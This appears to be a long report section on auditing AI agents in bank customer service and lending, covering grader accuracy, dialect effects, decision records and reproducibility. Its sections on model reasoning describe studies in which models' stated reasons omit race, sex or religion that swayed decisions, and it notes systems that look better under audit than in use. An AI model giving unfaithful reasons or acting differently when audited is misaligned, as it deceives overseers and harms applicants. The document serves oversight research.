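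Klarna has continued to expand its use of AI. In November 2025 it said the assistant was doing the work of 853 employees and had saved $60 million, according to Customer Experience Dive (2025). Its results show that spending on customer service and operations rose 20% between the third quarters of 2024 and 2025, from $44 million to $53 million (Klarna). Revenue grew by 26%, so the assistant may still have saved money. In February 2026 Siemiatkowski said that a growing share of Klarna's staff would be supporting customers (Mukherjee (2026), in *Sweden's Klarna surpasses $1 billion in fourth-quarter revenue*). The company opened a waiting list for a personal AI assistant in November (Klarna's *From returns to restaurant bookings* (2026)).

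Klarna reported good satisfaction scores both before and after its chief executive admitted to lower quality. An analyst at the research firm Forrester told Customer Experience Dive that customers had complained of generic answers and that the assistant couldn't handle complicated questions. The scores and the complaints could both be accurate if the assistant mostly received easy questions, as the following invented figures illustrate.

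| | Share of simple cases | Satisfied, simple cases | Satisfied, complex cases | Satisfied overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI assistant | 90% | 85% | 35% | 80% |
| Employees | 25% | 95% | 75% | 80% |

Employees score 10 points higher than the agent on simple cases and 40 points higher on complex ones, yet the overall scores are equal. A bank should therefore compare satisfaction within each type of problem, just as it compares approval rates among applicants of similar risk. It should also classify cases by what the customer first asked. Otherwise, when the agent passes difficult customers to employees, its failures will lower the employees' scores.

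The fall in repeat inquiries is ambiguous for a similar reason. Customers may have returned less often because the assistant solved their problems or because they stopped expecting it to. Gergely Orosz, a technology writer who tested the assistant, found that it repeated help documents accurately and then quickly transferred him to a person. An assistant like that can reduce employees' workload without doing much harm, as long as customers can still reach a person.

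### Commonwealth Bank of Australia's voice bot

In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot to answer calls. The bank had said that the bot reduced calls by 2,000 a week, according to Bloomberg's *Commonwealth Bank Reverses Job Cuts Decision Over AI Chatbots*. But the Finance Sector Union reported in *WIN* that call volumes were rising, and that the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer phones.

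The union took the bank to Australia's workplace tribunal, and in August the bank reversed the cuts. It told the trade publication HRD that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and apologised to the employees (*CBA reverses AI-triggered employee layoffs*). It also confirmed to Information Age that it had been wrong to decide the jobs were no longer needed.

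The bank admitted an error about staffing, but it did not admit that the bot served customers badly. Its claim about calls and the union's could both be true. If the bot resolved 2,000 calls a week while demand grew by 3,000, employees would still have 1,000 more calls to answer. To find out how much the bot helped, the bank could have sent a random half of callers to it and the rest directly to employees, then compared how many calls each half made over the next month, including repeat calls from people who had hung up on the bot.

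Employees noticed the problem before the bank acknowledged it. Overtime, long queues and managers answering phones are useful signals because a bank records them separately from the agent's statistics, and the agent can't improve them by closing cases early. They don't show which customers were worst affected, and neither Klarna nor Commonwealth Bank appears to have published service results by protected group.

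### How an automated grader works

A large bank's customers may have hundreds of thousands of conversations with its agents each month, far too many for employees to read. Banks can use an automated grader, a model that labels each conversation, for instance as unresolved. This lets them detect dissatisfaction among customers who never leave a rating or complain.

The bank first needs a labelling scheme with separate, precise labels for whether the conversation ended with the problem unsolved, whether the customer asked for an employee and failed to reach one, and whether the customer expressed dissatisfaction. The labels need to be separate because a polite customer may leave without a solution and an angry one may have received a correct refusal. The scheme should include examples of difficult cases, such as sarcasm ("great, thanks a lot") or a customer who thanks the agent for a refund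 that never arrives. A label for unfair treatment is much less reliable, because detecting unfairness often requires comparing two customers' outcomes. The chat with the woman offered 14% would not show a grader that a similar man was offered 11%.

Next, two employees separately label a random sample of conversations without seeing the grader's answers. If they often disagree, the scheme is too vague to test the grader against. Simple agreement can look deceptively high when dissatisfaction is rare. If each employee marked 7% of conversations at random, they would still agree on 87% of them, mostly because both would mark nearly everything as satisfactory. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this:

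kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

With 90% agreement, kappa is (0.90 − 0.87) ÷ (1 − 0.87), or about 0.23 on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement. The employees should then discuss their disagreements, revise the scheme and label a new sample.

Even careful employees reviewing a sample of conversations see only the text, and a conversation that reads well may have left the customer's problem unsolved. The bank should therefore phone some of the customers in the sample and check their accounts.

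### Correcting for the grader's errors

The checked sample gives the bank two measures of accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of dissatisfied customers whom the grader flags, and specificity is the share of other customers whom it correctly leaves unflagged. Suppose that sensitivity is 80%, specificity is 95%, and the grader flags 10% of conversations. The true rate of dissatisfaction is:

true rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

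This gives (0.10 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.05 ÷ 0.75, or 6.7%. Out of 10,000 conversations, about 667 involve a dissatisfied customer, and the grader flags 533 of them. It wrongly flags 467 of the other 9,333. Nearly half of the 1,000 flags are mistakes, even though the grader classifies 94% of all conversations correctly.

The correction is very sensitive to errors in specificity. If the true specificity were 93%, the same flag rate would imply only 4.1% dissatisfaction, and at 90%, false alarms alone could account for every flag. A bank therefore can't rely on a specificity figure that a supplier measured on another company's chats.

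Sampling flagged and unflagged conversations separately gives a more precise estimate for the same amount of reading. If employees read 1,000 conversations chosen at random, they can estimate the 6.7% rate to within about 1.5 percentage points. If they instead read 300 flagged and 700 unflagged conversations, they can multiply the share of dissatisfied customers in each set by that set's share of all conversations and add the results. This reduces the margin of error to about 1 point, which would take about 2,500 conversations with purely random sampling. The grader helps choose which conversations employees read, and the final estimate is based on the employees' judgement.

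### When the grader understands some customers less well

A grader's errors can also hide differences between groups. Suppose speakers of one dialect are dissatisfied at the same 6.7% rate, but the grader detects only 60% of their dissatisfaction because they express it in unfamiliar phrases. Specificity is still 95%.

| Per 10,000 conversations | Other customers | Speakers of the dialect |
|---|---|---|
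| Dissatisfied | 667 | 667 |
| Correctly flagged | 533 | 400 |
| Wrongly flagged | 467 | 467 |
| Flag rate | 10.0% | 8.7% |
| Dissatisfied but missed | 133 | 267 |

The dialect's speakers seem happier, but the grader misses twice as many of those who are dissatisfied. Applying the bank's general correction to their flag rate gives 4.9%, still well below the true 6.7%, because the correction assumes a sensitivity of 80%. If the bank sends an apology or a human helper to everyone the grader flags, it will also help fewer of the dissatisfied dialect speakers.

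The grader could also overstate the group's dissatisfaction. If it misclassified ordinary phrases in the dialect as anger, so that its specificity fell to 90%, it would flag 13.3% of the group's conversations. The bank would then believe that it was serving the group unusually badly.

To avoid both mistakes, the bank needs reviewers to check a sample from each group, including some reviewers who speak the group's dialect or language. Those who don't may misread the same phrases the grader misreads, and will then mark its errors as correct. The bank can also give the grader matched messages in two dialects, like those proposed earlier for testing refunds, and apply McNemar's test to the labels. This would isolate the effect of dialect, though invented messages might be easier to understand than real ones.

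### What is known about graders in use

Public evidence on graders in finance mostly covers their risks, not their measured accuracy. The Financial Ombudsman Service reports that British firms increasingly use AI to sort incoming cases and analyse customers' sentiment, which it accepts can speed up replies. It warns that rigid or opaque systems could filter out customers with complex or unusual vulnerabilities, and it wants the FCA to ask firms for evidence that their systems identify and support vulnerable people. Harris repeats the warning. Neither gives error rates, and no bank seems to have published its grader's sensitivity and specificity, let alone separate figures for different dialects. The 80%, 95% and 60% in the examples are therefore assumptions, and a real grader could be much better or worse.

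A grader may grade the same conversation differently each time. In the experiment on moral judgements described earlier, one GPT model sometimes changed its answers to identical prompts. A bank can measure how often its own grader does this by submitting the same conversations twice. Consistent grades would not prove accuracy, since a grader can make the same mistake every time.

An update to the grader can also look like a change in service. If an update lowered specificity from 95% to 94%, the flag rate in the example would rise from 10% to 10.9% with no change in customers' experience. With enough conversations, a CUSUM chart would raise an alarm. The bank can guard against this by keeping a set of conversations labelled by employees and rerunning the grader on it after every update. It can also do so at regular intervals, in case the supplier changes the grader without notice. The bank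 should add new conversations to the set from time to time, because customers' problems and phrases change, and some customers now use AI to write their messages.

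## Stated reasons, activity records and attempts to reproduce a decision

A bank can learn from complaints and graded conversations that an agent served someone badly, but they seldom show why. Decision counts have the same limitation. An auditor may know that an agent approves 60% of one group and 48% of another without knowing why it refused the courier. The trace of the courier's application could explain the refusal, because it would show that the first agent left out one company's payments. A single trace may have gaps, but it can expose an error that would take hundreds of decisions to detect statistically, and it shows the bank which agent to repair. The agent's stated reason is even easier to obtain, since lenders must give refused applicants reasons anyway, but it may be false.

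### What a usable record holds

| Part of the record | In the courier's application | What it lets an auditor do |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The form and the bank statements, as they were that day | Check whether the agent read them correctly |
| Tool calls and responses | The request for a credit report, and the report that came back | Tell a failed lookup from a bad judgement |
| Messages between agents | The monthly income of $2,900, and any remark about irregular earnings | Find which agent introduced an error |
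| Versions and settings | The model, its instructions, the lending policy and any randomness setting | Rerun the case under the original conditions |
| Output | The refusal, the stated reason and the notice | Compare the reason with the rest of the record |

*Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) adds errors, repeated attempts and the way the firm's software interpreted the agent's answer to the list of things to record. The software usually has to extract a decision from the model's text. In Khatchadourian's experiments, when the software found no valid decision, it entered a default such as "investigate", and the logs didn't mark which decisions were defaults. A lender with the same flaw could refuse applicants when no model had decided to. The logs also listed a randomness setting of zero for some requests that didn't specify one.

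With a good record, an auditor can ask three separate questions: whether the stated reason matches what caused the decision, whether the system would give the same output if it received the case again today, and whether she can recover the original decision and the steps that led to it. An agent might refuse the same applicant every time it runs and give a false reason each time. A bank can't rerun a case if its supplier has retired the model, but it may still have a complete record of what happened.

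### Whether models mention what influenced them

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. If that reasoning named every factor that influenced the answer, an auditor could search it for mentions of race or sex. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested this idea on hiring. They gave models real résumés under names that suggested Black or white men or women, and added realistic details such as a description of the company or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Every prompt warned the model against discrimination, but interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates.

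The models' explanations did not reveal this. For three models, keyword searches and a review by GPT-4o found no explanation that mentioned race or gender. Karvonen and Marks also examined Claude 4 Sonnet's longer reasoning in a setting where it chose Black and female candidates 10 to 11 points more often. Its decision changed when the name changed on 63 résumés, and its reasoning didn't acknowledge race or gender in any of those cases. Some of the changes may have been random, with no influence of race or gender to acknowledge. But chance is very unlikely to explain the whole gap, so the names almost certainly caused at least some of them.

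*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test on lending, with seven models and 2,500 synthetic loan applications. A language model, rather than the researchers, read 30 applications and suggested which details might sway a decision. For each suggestion, a model wrote paired versions of the applications, and the researchers applied McNemar's test to the decisions. Another model then read the reasoning in the pairs where the decision had changed. The researchers classed an influence as unmentioned if the reasoning cited it in 30% or fewer of those pairs.

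| Detail that raised the approval rate | Models with a significant, unmentioned effect (of 7) | Size of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Female applicant | 5 | 1.5 to 2.8 points |
| Proficient English | 3 | 2.1 to 4.8 points |
| Formal tone | 2 | 3.3 to 4.4 points |
| Minority race or ethnicity | 2 | 2.0 to 6.0 points |
| Minority religion | 1 | 3.7 points |

In one pair of applications, a sentence about the applicant's religion changed Claude Sonnet 4's decision. The model never cited religion. It treated the same debt-to-income ratio as prohibitive in one version and as outweighed by good credit in the other.

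The test probably understates the problem, because it counts any dismissal of a factor as a mention. Grok 4.1 Fast often noted an applicant's background and called it irrelevant to lending. If the background changed the decision anyway, the stated reasoning was false, but the test would not have counted the background as an unmentioned influence. The method also misses some biases. It caught 85% of those that Arcuschin and colleagues planted by giving a model secret instructions.

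For lenders, the main lesson is that reasoning which never mentions a protected characteristic is not evidence that the characteristic had no effect. The size and direction of the effects are less likely to carry over to real lending, because the applications were synthetic, each decision came from a single request rather than an agent with tools, and the models date from 2025. The effects also favoured women and minorities, whereas Bowen and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo penalised Black applicants. The results on language matter to banks because English proficiency can be a proxy for national origin, and an audit that changes only names would miss bias based on it.

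### Explanations of a statistical score

Some lenders may use a statistical model to make the decision and a language model only to explain it. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, built such a system with data on 32,581 loan applications. They used two standard methods to estimate how much each factor had raised or lowered an applicant's risk, and a small language model to describe the four most important factors in prose. In the case they audited, the text described three of the four as increasing the risk when the estimates showed they had reduced it.

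One case from a model with 2.7 billion parameters is weak evidence of how often a larger model would make this mistake. A bank could catch it by checking the direction of each claim against the estimates before sending the explanation. The estimates are also uncertain, since the two methods largely agreed on which factors mattered but not on their order. Leaving the estimates out doesn't help, since language models generally did poorly at inferring which factors mattered most to a credit model when the researchers didn't supply a ranking (*Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools*, 2026).

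### When a true reason is incomplete

A decision can have more than one sufficient cause. Suppose an agent refuses an applicant who has high debts and recent missed payments, either of which would be enough for a refusal, and the notice mentions only the debts. If an auditor removes the missed payments from the file, the agent still refuses, so the debts seem to be the real cause. But if she removes only the debts, the agent also refuses, so the debts seem not to matter.

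Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that common tests of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. They argue that an auditor should choose a test based on the explanation's purpose. They applied this approach to a US bank's proposed method for selecting the reasons given in denial notices, and found that the purpose of the notices justified some of the choices made in the method but did not settle others.

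Applicants usually want to know what they would have to change to be approved. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) tested whether explanations from 20 models would help them work this out. The cases came from seven sets of rules, including those for American food assistance, public housing and student aid. In one case, a family applying for public housing had too many assets and also owned a suitable home. The model's explanation correctly cited the assets, but if the family had reduced them and reapplied, the rules would have excluded it again because of the home.

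Among explanations of denials with several grounds, 17,859 gave at least one complete and correct reason, but in 37% of these, no change to the facts cited would have reversed the decision. For the strongest commercial models, 92% to 99% of explanations of such denials cited facts that could have reversed the decision if changed. Asking for every ground improved the weaker models' explanations. None of the cases involved credit, where a score can combine many factors and the grounds for refusal may be harder to separate.

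The courier's notice would pass all these tests. The third agent refused her only because of her recorded debt ratio, and would have approved her if the ratio had been lower. The stated reason matches the decision but depends on a false income figure. An auditor therefore also has to check the facts behind a stated reason, which requires the trace.

### The same decision by different routes

Agents can reach the same decision again by a different route. In *DFAH-Bench*, Khatchadourian (2026) ran GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 three times each on every one of 100 invented cases about transaction alerts and errors in financial data. On average, 94% to 95% of runs gave the most common decision for their case, but only 45% to 52% followed the most common route, meaning the same tools, requests to those tools and results.

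Many such differences, like a reworded note, are harmless, but others change the information the agent has. In one case, Claude searched for earlier errors of the same type in all three runs, but in the first it worded the search slightly differently and found nothing. The other two runs found a record of 50 similar cases, all of which had been sent to a person. Claude escalated the case in all three runs, but the missing record could have changed the outcome in a less clear-cut case.

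### Han's verifiability gap

Han (2026), in *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, asks what a bank can still prove about a decision months later. Han defines the "verifiability gap" as the shortfall between the evidence needed to justify a decision that the bank let an agent make and the evidence an auditor still has:

verifiability gap = the larger of 0 and (verification required − verification available)

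The evidence required increases with the agent's authority, so an agent that refuses loans on its own needs stronger evidence than one that summarises files for an underwriter. The evidence required also depends on who is checking and what standard they apply. The evidence available depends on whether the auditor can explain the decision and whether she can reproduce it, which often becomes harder as systems change.

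The gap applies to one decision at a time and is separate from bias. A bank may be unable to substantiate a decision even when it was fair, and perfect documentation doesn't rule out bias. Han doesn't calculate the gap for any actual decision, so the formula is more a way of organising the problem than a measurement. The experiments measure only reproducibility, not whether explanations are accurate.

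### Supplier updates

To study the effect of model updates, Han wrote 32 scenarios, eight each on credit, trading, money-laundering alerts and rebalancing investments, and ran them three times on each of four releases of Claude Opus, issued over 185 days. The second release made the same decisions as the first in all 32 scenarios. The third and fourth each matched the first in 29 of 32 (90.6%), but they departed from it on different scenarios. Every changed decision was more cautious, such as holding an investment rather than buying more. The changed decisions may well have been better, but a bank with only the latest release could not use it to reproduce the original ones.

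Suppliers can also remove settings that an auditor needs. Temperature controls how much randomness a model uses when choosing words, and setting it to zero makes answers as repeatable as possible, but Claude Opus 5 rejects requests that do this. When Han ran a small open model locally at temperature zero, every run gave the same decision. With the randomness uncontrolled, a single agent gave its usual decision in 83% of runs and a group of ten agents did so in 74%.

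The commercial model, Claude Opus 5, was far more consistent. Without the temperature setting, it departed from its usual decision once in 960 runs, when it referred a clear loan approval for further review. Losing control of temperature may therefore matter little to a strong model's final decision, at least in simple scenarios, whereas a new release had a much larger effect.

### The arrangement of agents

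Han then kept the model and scenarios the same and changed only the number of agents sharing the work. With temperature at zero, a single agent always repeated its decisions, and so did a group of ten. But the single agent and the group made the same decision in only 16 of the 32 scenarios. A bank that split one agent's job among ten could therefore change its lending decisions substantially without editing its lending policy.

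In a longer experiment without a temperature setting, Han used up to 50 agents. Only the first three saw the case. The others read reports from earlier agents, and the last one made the decision. The table gives results for Llama 3.2, a model with 3 billion parameters. The last column shows how varied the decisions were within each type of scenario, from 0 (all the same) to 1 (evenly spread across the permitted actions).

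| Agents | Runs that gave the usual decision | Variety of decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 0.32 |
| 5 | 75% | 0.34 |
| 10 | 79% | 0.37 |
| 40 | 88% | 0.09 |
| 50 | 85% | 0.09 |

The system's decisions became more repeatable again at 40 agents because it treated nearly every scenario of a given type alike. For example, it escalated all eight money-laundering alerts, although a single agent had cleared some of them.

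No two runs of the same scenario left identical records, but this finding is weak because a single changed word makes records differ. Han also ran a looser comparison, using only the numbers and recommended actions at each step. On this measure, a single agent's runs matched in 25% of scenarios, while runs by groups of five or more agents never matched. Part of this drop comes from the measure itself, because larger groups have more steps that must all match.

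### Why later agents can't restore lost information

Han also proves that information lost at one handoff cannot be recovered later in the chain. Suppose two couriers apply for the same loan. One earns $2,900 a month and the other earns $3,600, but the first agent misreads the second courier's statements and reports $2,900 for her too. If the two reports are otherwise identical, the next agent can't tell the applicants apart, however capable it is. Neither can any later agent, or an auditor who has only the later messages.

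The bank therefore can't reconstruct the decision unless it stores the relevant information the summaries left out, however many other records it keeps.

The proof assumes that each agent receives only what earlier agents pass on. If the deciding agent can open the bank statements itself, it might notice the missing payments. Han's experiments did not allow this, so they don't show that every system with many agents loses the ability to distinguish between cases. Adding agents also gave some of them more text to process, which may have contributed to the uniform decisions.

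### A score that moved by 0.0092

Han's clearest example of a lost decision comes from a simple statistical model rather than an AI agent. Han trained two versions of the model on real applications for home-equity credit. Both used the same five variables, but the newer one was trained on a third more data. The two versions ranked applicants by risk almost equally well on 1,937 applications not used in training, but their decisions differed on 23 of them (1.2%).

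One was application 2270. The policy was to deny applicants with a risk score of at least 0.55 and refer those with scores from 0.45 up to 0.55. The old version scored the applicant at 0.5580 and denied the application. The new version scored the applicant at 0.5488 and referred the application, so a difference of 0.0092 changed the outcome.

Each version's score was identical across ten runs, so an auditor who tested only the current version would find it perfectly repeatable. But she could not reproduce the denial, because the new version produces a referral, and any explanation she got from it would be for that referral. With the old version, Han recovered the original score and could also test the stated reasons. In three separate tests, changing a single factor turned the denial into a referral, as expected from the stated reasons.

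All 23 applications started within about 0.016 of a cutoff. After an update, an auditor with limited time should therefore look first at applicants near the cutoffs. If one group has more applicants there, the update may change more decisions about that group.

### Perfect repeatability without distinctions

For the last study, Han gave small open models 32 of the real credit applications. The old statistical model had denied 12, referred 10 and approved 10. With temperature set to zero, a single agent running on Llama 3.2 made the same decision and produced an identical record every time, but it approved all 32 applicants. This agent would get a perfect score on a repeatability test, and also on the adverse impact ratio, because it approved every group at the same rate.

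With 50 agents and no temperature setting, the same model denied 30 of the 32 applications. A larger model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, referred 30. A bank would quickly notice an approval rate of 100% or 0% in its decision log, but it would need to check the rate, because repeatability alone can't show whether an agent is distinguishing between applicants.

### How far Han's findings reach

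The studies show that these failures can happen, but not how often they happen at banks. Han invented the 32 scenarios to test particular situations, so they are not a random sample of a bank's cases. Even if they were, three changed decisions would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 25%. The credit applications were real, but there were only 32 of them, and the study doesn't compare the agents' decisions with actual repayment.

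Most of the experiments on groups of agents used models far weaker than those a large bank could buy. In a smaller check, Claude Sonnet 5 repeated its decisions more reliably, but the variety of its decisions also fell by 68% in the largest group tested. The evidence from the two statistical models is stronger because it covers nearly 2,000 real applications and because the same thing can happen in any system with a cutoff.

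Han also suggests that one supplier's update could affect many lenders at once. Two systems owned by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac handled 78% to 90% of automated assessments each year in a sample of 24.4 million mortgage applications from six states between 2019 and 2023. These lenders relied heavily on shared suppliers, but the two systems are not AI agents. Han presents no evidence that an update has left several lenders unable to reproduce their decisions.

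### Complete logs and fixed versions

An engineer could reply that the verifiability gap comes mostly from poor record-keeping. Nakajima (2026), in *The Log is the Agent*, describes software that stores every response from a model or tool. To replay a case, it reuses the stored responses instead of calling the model again, so the replay works even if the supplier has retired the model. A demonstration that used prerecorded responses for 103 model calls and 48 tool calls produced identical records each time.

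*Repair or Resample?* (2026) lists the conditions for this kind of replay. The task, code and settings must stay the same, and the system's own software must always take the same step when given the same information. The log must contain every response, outside input and scheduling decision that affected the run. The software must also check that each stored response belongs to the request being answered.

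If a bank meets these conditions, it can recover the original decision and the steps that led to it. For application 2270, the log would contain the 0.5580 score and the message that gave the courier's income as $2,900. This addresses much of Han's concern about supplier updates, but the bank still has to know that its log is complete.

Records from repeated runs can agree and still be incomplete. In another part of DFAH-Bench, Khatchadourian deleted either the first tool call or every tool call from the records of 48 runs. The damaged records still agreed perfectly across repeated runs, because the same calls were missing from each. A check for required tools caught only half of the damaged records. Comparing them with a separate list, written as each tool finished, caught them all. A bank should therefore keep such a list, preferably in a separate system. In the experiment, the same program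 produced both records, so a single fault could have affected both.

Even a complete log of what happened may not show why. For example, an auditor might want to know whether the first agent would have counted the courier's missing payments if she had had a different surname. The log can't show this, because the agent never received an application with that surname. The auditor would have to run the altered application on the original model, several times if the model's answers vary.

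| What the bank kept | What an auditor could establish |
|---|---|
| Decision log | The bank refused the courier because of a recorded debt ratio of 40% |
| Complete trace | The first agent left out the fourth company's payments |
| Complete trace and the original system | Whether the agent would have counted them under another surname |

A bank can run such tests for as long as it has access to a fixed version of the model. In Han's 320 runs, a dated release of Claude Haiku with temperature set to zero departed from its usual decision only once. Model retirement, which Facchini documented, is a bigger problem. A bank can avoid it by running an open model on its own computers and keeping a copy of each version, along with the tools and instructions used with that version.

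Han recommends that the bank keep the model itself where possible, and reapprove an agent whenever its model, arrangement or tools change materially. If the supplier won't provide the model, the bank can run a different one locally or give the agent less authority.

*CredWise* (Tiwari, 2026) describes a research prototype that takes the last approach. A statistical model calculates the risk score, agents look up lending policy and gather figures, and a person makes the decision. The prototype stores the model, the steps that prepare its data and the cutoff separately, so an auditor can recalculate any score. Recalculation alone would not have helped the courier, whose credit score was correct. Someone would still have had to compare the income in her file with her bank statements.

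## Whether review after the fact protects consumers

A bank can learn from a complete trace why its agents refused the courier, but this helps her only if someone reads the trace, corrects her income and reopens her case. By then she may have borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate or lost weeks of work. Review after the fact may therefore record harm without preventing it, but some harm can be found no other way, and several of the supposed alternatives have the same weaknesses.

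### The case for reviewing outputs afterwards

Real customers expose faults that nobody thought to test for. Suppose an agent mishandles one customer in 2,000, perhaps those whose salaries arrive in two currencies. A bank that tests 1,000 typical cases before launch has only about a 39% chance of including at least one such customer. If the agent then serves 200,000 customers a year, about 100 will have the problem, and their cases will be in the bank's records.

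Checking afterwards also keeps service fast. In July 2026 the FCA published a review of how firms monitor customer outcomes under the Consumer Duty. One firm in the review had introduced in-app chat and used AI to route queries. According to the law firm CMS's *FCA Review*, the average time to a first response fell from 22 hours to under two minutes, and the time to resolve a query fell from four days to under three hours. The firm would probably have lost much of that gain if an employee had needed to approve every message. However, these figures measure only speed, and some cases that closed quickly may not have been solved.

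Records also make redress possible. Consumers harmed by a firm's use of AI in breach of FCA rules have several routes to redress, including the Financial Ombudsman Service, according to Mondaq's account of the regulator's 2024 *AI Update*. But many harmed customers don't complain, and a process that relies on complaints misses them. A bank with good records can look for them itself. In the earlier example with 250 misread incomes, the bank could rerun the stored bank statements through a corrected tool, find all 250 applicants and offer loans to the 160 or so who should have had them.

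Money can repair part of the damage. If the courier borrowed her $12,000 elsewhere at 25% over three years instead of from the bank at 14%, she would pay about $2,400 more in interest. The bank could refund that, but it would be much harder to estimate what she lost from the deliveries she missed while she had no van.

Finally, after-the-fact review suits rules that concern outcomes. The Consumer Duty doesn't prescribe how an agent must work, so a firm can't show that it complies without looking at what happened to customers. In *AI and the UK Financial Conduct Authority* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale advises firms to test AI outputs for fairness, suitability and foreseeable harm, and to keep records of the monitoring and any fixes. *FCA Board Focuses on AI*, by Davis, Maclean and colleagues, reports that when the duty was new, the FCA's board asked how anyone could "foresee harm" from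 AI. Review partly answers that question, because a firm that has found a fault in its records would struggle to claim that it couldn't foresee the next instance.

### Harm that comes before the alarm

The most serious objection is delay. In the earlier example of an agent that became slightly stricter with minority applicants, about 77 extra denials occurred before an ordinary statistical test could reliably detect the change. Better methods shorten the delay but can't eliminate it, because they can detect harm only after some customers have suffered it.

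Whether review after the fact protects consumers depends on what the bank can put right. If the bank wrongly refuses a buyer a mortgage and she loses the house, it can reimburse only her survey and legal fees.

A bank can reduce such harm by requiring a person to approve the agent's decisions before they take effect, but checking every decision is expensive. If an agent refuses 4,000 applications a month and each check takes 15 minutes, checking every refusal takes 1,000 hours a month, or the work of about seven full-time employees. If 400 of those refusals affect a house purchase, checking only those takes 100 hours, which most lenders could afford.

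Banks may put safeguards on the wrong actions. According to a draft report described by the law firm Freshfields, some financial institutions restrict an agent's dealings with external systems unless a person approves, and place controls on transactions, particularly those that involve customers' funds. These are sensible precautions against theft and error, but refusing a loan moves no money, and a wrongful refusal costs the bank only some lost profit, which its accounts won't show. A rule that required approval only for large payments would therefore not protect the courier.

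The Mills review for the FCA recommended a similar limit on the regulator's own AI, according to Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services*. The FCA should develop AI that recommends decisions or prepares them for approval, but not AI that acts while people merely observe. Human supervisors would remain responsible for key decisions. Banks could usefully consider the same standard, although an FCA supervisor makes far fewer decisions than a customer service agent does.

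### What staged release can and can't limit

Another way to limit harm is to release an agent to a small share of customers first. Suppose an agent overcharges 2% of the customers it serves, and they notice when their statements arrive a month later. If the bank uses the agent for all 50,000 of its customers that month, it overcharges 1,000 people. If it starts with 5% of them, it overcharges 50.

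Staged release does less to limit harm from small differences between groups, because detecting them depends on how many cases the agent has handled. If the bank sends only a tenth of applications to the agent, an ordinary test will take ten times as long to detect the same gap, and the agent will wrongly refuse just as many people in the meantime.

The remedy is to examine each case more closely while there are few cases. An employee can compare the income the agent recorded with the bank statements. If the agent misreads one in eight files from people with several employers, checking 30 such files gives a 98% chance of finding at least one mistake. The bank can also choose at random which applicants go to the agent, and compare their results with those of applicants who go through the old process. A recession would affect both groups, so it wouldn't look like a fault in the agent.

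The FCA runs a scheme of this kind, called AI Live Testing, for firms that are ready to use AI with real customers. It planned two cohorts of roughly five to ten firms each, the first due to start in October 2025 and the second in April 2026. It promised an evaluation report at the end of the process, after about 12 months. The scheme gives the regulator a close view of a few systems, but most firms will have to stage their own releases. Some already do so for other purposes. Regulation Tomorrow (2026) reported in September that some firms using advanced AI in cyber security began with targeted uses to find out whether they were ready for wider deployment.

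A bank also needs to be able to limit an agent's scale after launch, when it discovers a fault and wants to stop. The draft report that Freshfields describes includes "kill switches" for immediate intervention. Switching off a lending agent is easy if underwriters can take over its cases. Switching off an agent that answers 20,000 customers a day is much harder if the bank has cut the staff who used to answer them, because it would have to choose between giving customers bad answers and giving them none. The bank should therefore decide before launch who will take over from the agent and what level of error will trigger the change.

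### People who never reach a decision

An agent can discourage people, steer them to another product or fail to answer them. None of these people appear in a log of approvals and refusals.

In group A, 800 of the 1,000 people who enquire complete an application, and 480 get a loan. In group B, the agent asks more questions and requests more documents, so only 600 of the 1,000 who enquire complete an application, and 360 get a loan. The approval rate for completed applications is 60% in both groups, so the adverse impact ratio is 1.00. But 48% of the people who enquire in group A get a loan, compared with 36% in group B, a ratio of 0.75.

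This objection applies more to the data firms usually choose than to after-the-fact review in general. A bank can log every enquiry from the first message and record how far each person got. In its July review, the FCA counted it as good practice to define a good outcome for each stage, from first contact to the end of the relationship and sometimes beyond. CMS also describes a firm that analysed its rejected applicants to check whether its sales channels were reaching the people the product was meant for. That analysis could show that a product attracts people who don't qualify, but it wouldn't cover people who gave up before applying.

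Enquiry data have two drawbacks. People leave for many reasons, including a better offer elsewhere, so a gap between groups in completed applications is only a reason to investigate. The bank also may not know a visitor's name or address, and then it can't estimate which group she belongs to.

Test customers avoid both problems. The bank or a regulator can send the agent matched enquiries from invented people, then compare how often it describes the product, invites an application, asks for extra documents or suggests something more expensive for each group. If the agent invites 80% of one group and 70% of the other to apply, about 290 enquiries from each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and matched pairs may need fewer. But this method misses people who never contact the bank because they expect a refusal. The bank can reach them only through surveys.

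A system can also look better under audit than in ordinary use, so a bank should compare its test results with records from ordinary customers.

Some people need to be able to avoid the agent altogether. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard warns firms against making AI the default in a way that gives worse service to people who can't or won't use it, for instance because of a disability, their language or low confidence. It wants routes without AI to remain available in practice. In a survey of financial services leaders, 40% of organisations named digital exclusion as a major risk for vulnerable customers, but only 24% assessed it when introducing AI and 29% built in a route to human support (Financial Reporter's *Financial services leaders admit AI strategies risk harming vulnerable customers*).

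### Reviewers who accept biased advice

Human approval protects customers only if the reviewer notices when the agent is wrong. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), an experiment with about 1,400 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The participants made hiring and lending decisions with recommendations from either an AI system designed to be fair or a generic one that discriminated.

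The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. Decisions made with the fair system showed less gender bias, although participants' own prejudices still affected them. In later interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and the researchers concluded that people need guidance on when to override a recommendation.

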